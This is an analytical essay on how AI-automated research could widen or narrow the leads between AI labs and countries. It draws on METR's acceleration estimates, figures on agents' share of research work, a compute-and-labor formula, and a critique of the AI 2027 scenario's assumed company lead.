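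Job changes and conversations might also stop spreading knowledge between labs, while products and distillation still did. If the domestic rival's copying rate fell to the foreign rival's 10%, then in case A the domestic rival would gradually fall back to seven months behind, level with the foreign lab. The American lead would again depend on one company.

A lab whose AI didn't speed up its research would fall further behind, and how far depends on how it keeps up now. In case A, a domestic rival that stayed at the old speed while the leader went ten times faster would settle 2.8 months behind instead of two, because it gets most of its progress from copying. In case B, it would settle more than nine months behind.

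These are mostly long-run figures, and a takeoff might end before the gaps settled. If every lab sped up on the same day, the domestic rival would start only two months' worth of old-pace progress behind, which the leader could now make in six days. If copying continued at its old rate, the rival's lag would shrink to about two weeks before growing back towards two months. This temporary narrowing is the wind in Kokotajlo's analogy, and it means the start of a shared acceleration may be the easiest time to catch the leader.

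### How much of the research AI does now

People still direct AI research at the leading labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, but very little of their output was high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

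The agents' share of the work is growing quickly. By October they were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, according to *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026). Without help, they finished 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though researchers may also have become better at choosing what to hand over. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents still failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

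Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development at Anthropic, up from under 1% in February, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Agents are weaker at open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two trials in which agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both.

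Labs still have employees who know their secrets. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who leaves OpenAI today can still explain such an insight to a new employer, whether a person or Codex thought of it first. Kokotajlo expects secrets to stop spreading this way.

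The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and that the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. One possible reason for the drop is that Anthropic was partly catching up.

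Public scores also suggest that progress has sped up. The top ECI score rose from about 159 in April to 174 in November, a pace of over 25 points a year, compared with the 14 that Epoch AI measured from September 2024. Changes to the index may account for a few points of the rise.

METR's report also contains an example of hoarding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that even describing how it uses AI in research would help its rivals.

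A doubling is much less than the tenfold speed-up in the table. If copying stayed at its old speed, a two-month lag would equal about four months of progress at the old pace, and a seven-month lag would equal about 13. If copying also doubled in speed, the lags would shrink to one month and a little under four months.

It also matters whether Anthropic's rivals have sped up. If they hadn't, a domestic rival in case B would fall from two months behind towards almost six. But OpenAI roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 within about a week, so Anthropic is probably not the only company that has sped up, though case B's gaps take months to open up. Google may be less far along. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's thresholds for automated and accelerated AI research as not reached. But each company defines its own thresholds, so such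 statements are hard to compare.

### When chips do the researchers' work

Automation would also make compute more important, by an argument that starts from Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment. If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress while compute kept growing as before, better methods must be arriving two to three times faster. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that

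speed of discovery ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling the speed takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range is four to nine, and rises to about ten after accounting for the easiest improvements being made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve.

The same formula suggests that a lab with a tenth of the leader's chips would fall further behind once AI takes over the research. While people do the research, the lab can make up for some of the shortage by hiring equally good staff. Its speed is then √0.1, or 32% of the leader's, a shortfall of 0.68. Once AI does the research, the lab has a tenth of the researchers as well as a tenth of the experiments, because both depend on chips. Its speed drops to 10% of the leader's, and its shortfall rises to 0.9. If it closes 10% of its gap each month, it settles nine months behind instead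 of about seven.

Replacing researchers with chips would be bad for China, which by Carnegie's count has more of the world's top AI researchers than the United States but has far fewer chips. It would also widen the gaps between American labs. SpaceXAI had about a third as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and by the same formula its shortfall would grow from 0.4 to 0.65. The formula is crude, and a lab with fewer chips might use them more cleverly, but the change seems unlikely to help a country or lab that has less compute than its rivals.

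### The company lead in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, assumes that competitors are three to nine months behind its fictional leading company, OpenBrain. Since o1, American rivals have taken about three months to beat each of OpenAI's leading models, which is the bottom of that range, and the near-tie of November 2026 was even closer. Three to nine months looks more like the Chinese lag. The scenario was nearly right about that lag. It put the main Chinese lab about six months behind in mid-2026, when estimates for Kimi K3 ranged from about four to seven months.

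OpenBrain stays ahead because it starts using AI to speed up its research sooner than its competitors do. In July 2027, other American companies release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. The Chinese lab is only two months behind by August, because it stole one of OpenBrain's models in February and had a spy passing on research secrets until shortly before August. OpenBrain's domestic rivals are therefore further behind than its foreign one, the opposite of what we would expect if leads were national.

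That order depends on the theft and on OpenBrain's secrecy, and the scenario itself gives a reason to doubt the secrecy. In May 2027, OpenBrain's employees still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of its secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Real labs have the same problem, so the other American companies would probably learn at least some of what the Chinese spy learned.

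If anything, the scenario's dates may be too late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as several months ahead of the scenario's timeline ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI). But the findings don't support the scenario's assumed company lead, because METR studied one lab and didn't measure the gap between labs.

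Even a short lead could become large at the speeds in the scenario. When OpenBrain's research multiplier reaches ten, overall progress is only about five times faster, because compute still grows at the normal rate. A two-month lag then equals ten months of progress at the old pace, half the figure in the table above. By September 2027, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of improvements in methods every week. At that speed, a rival three months behind lacks about 13 years of such improvements, and one a week behind, as OpenAI was in November 2026, lacks a year's worth.
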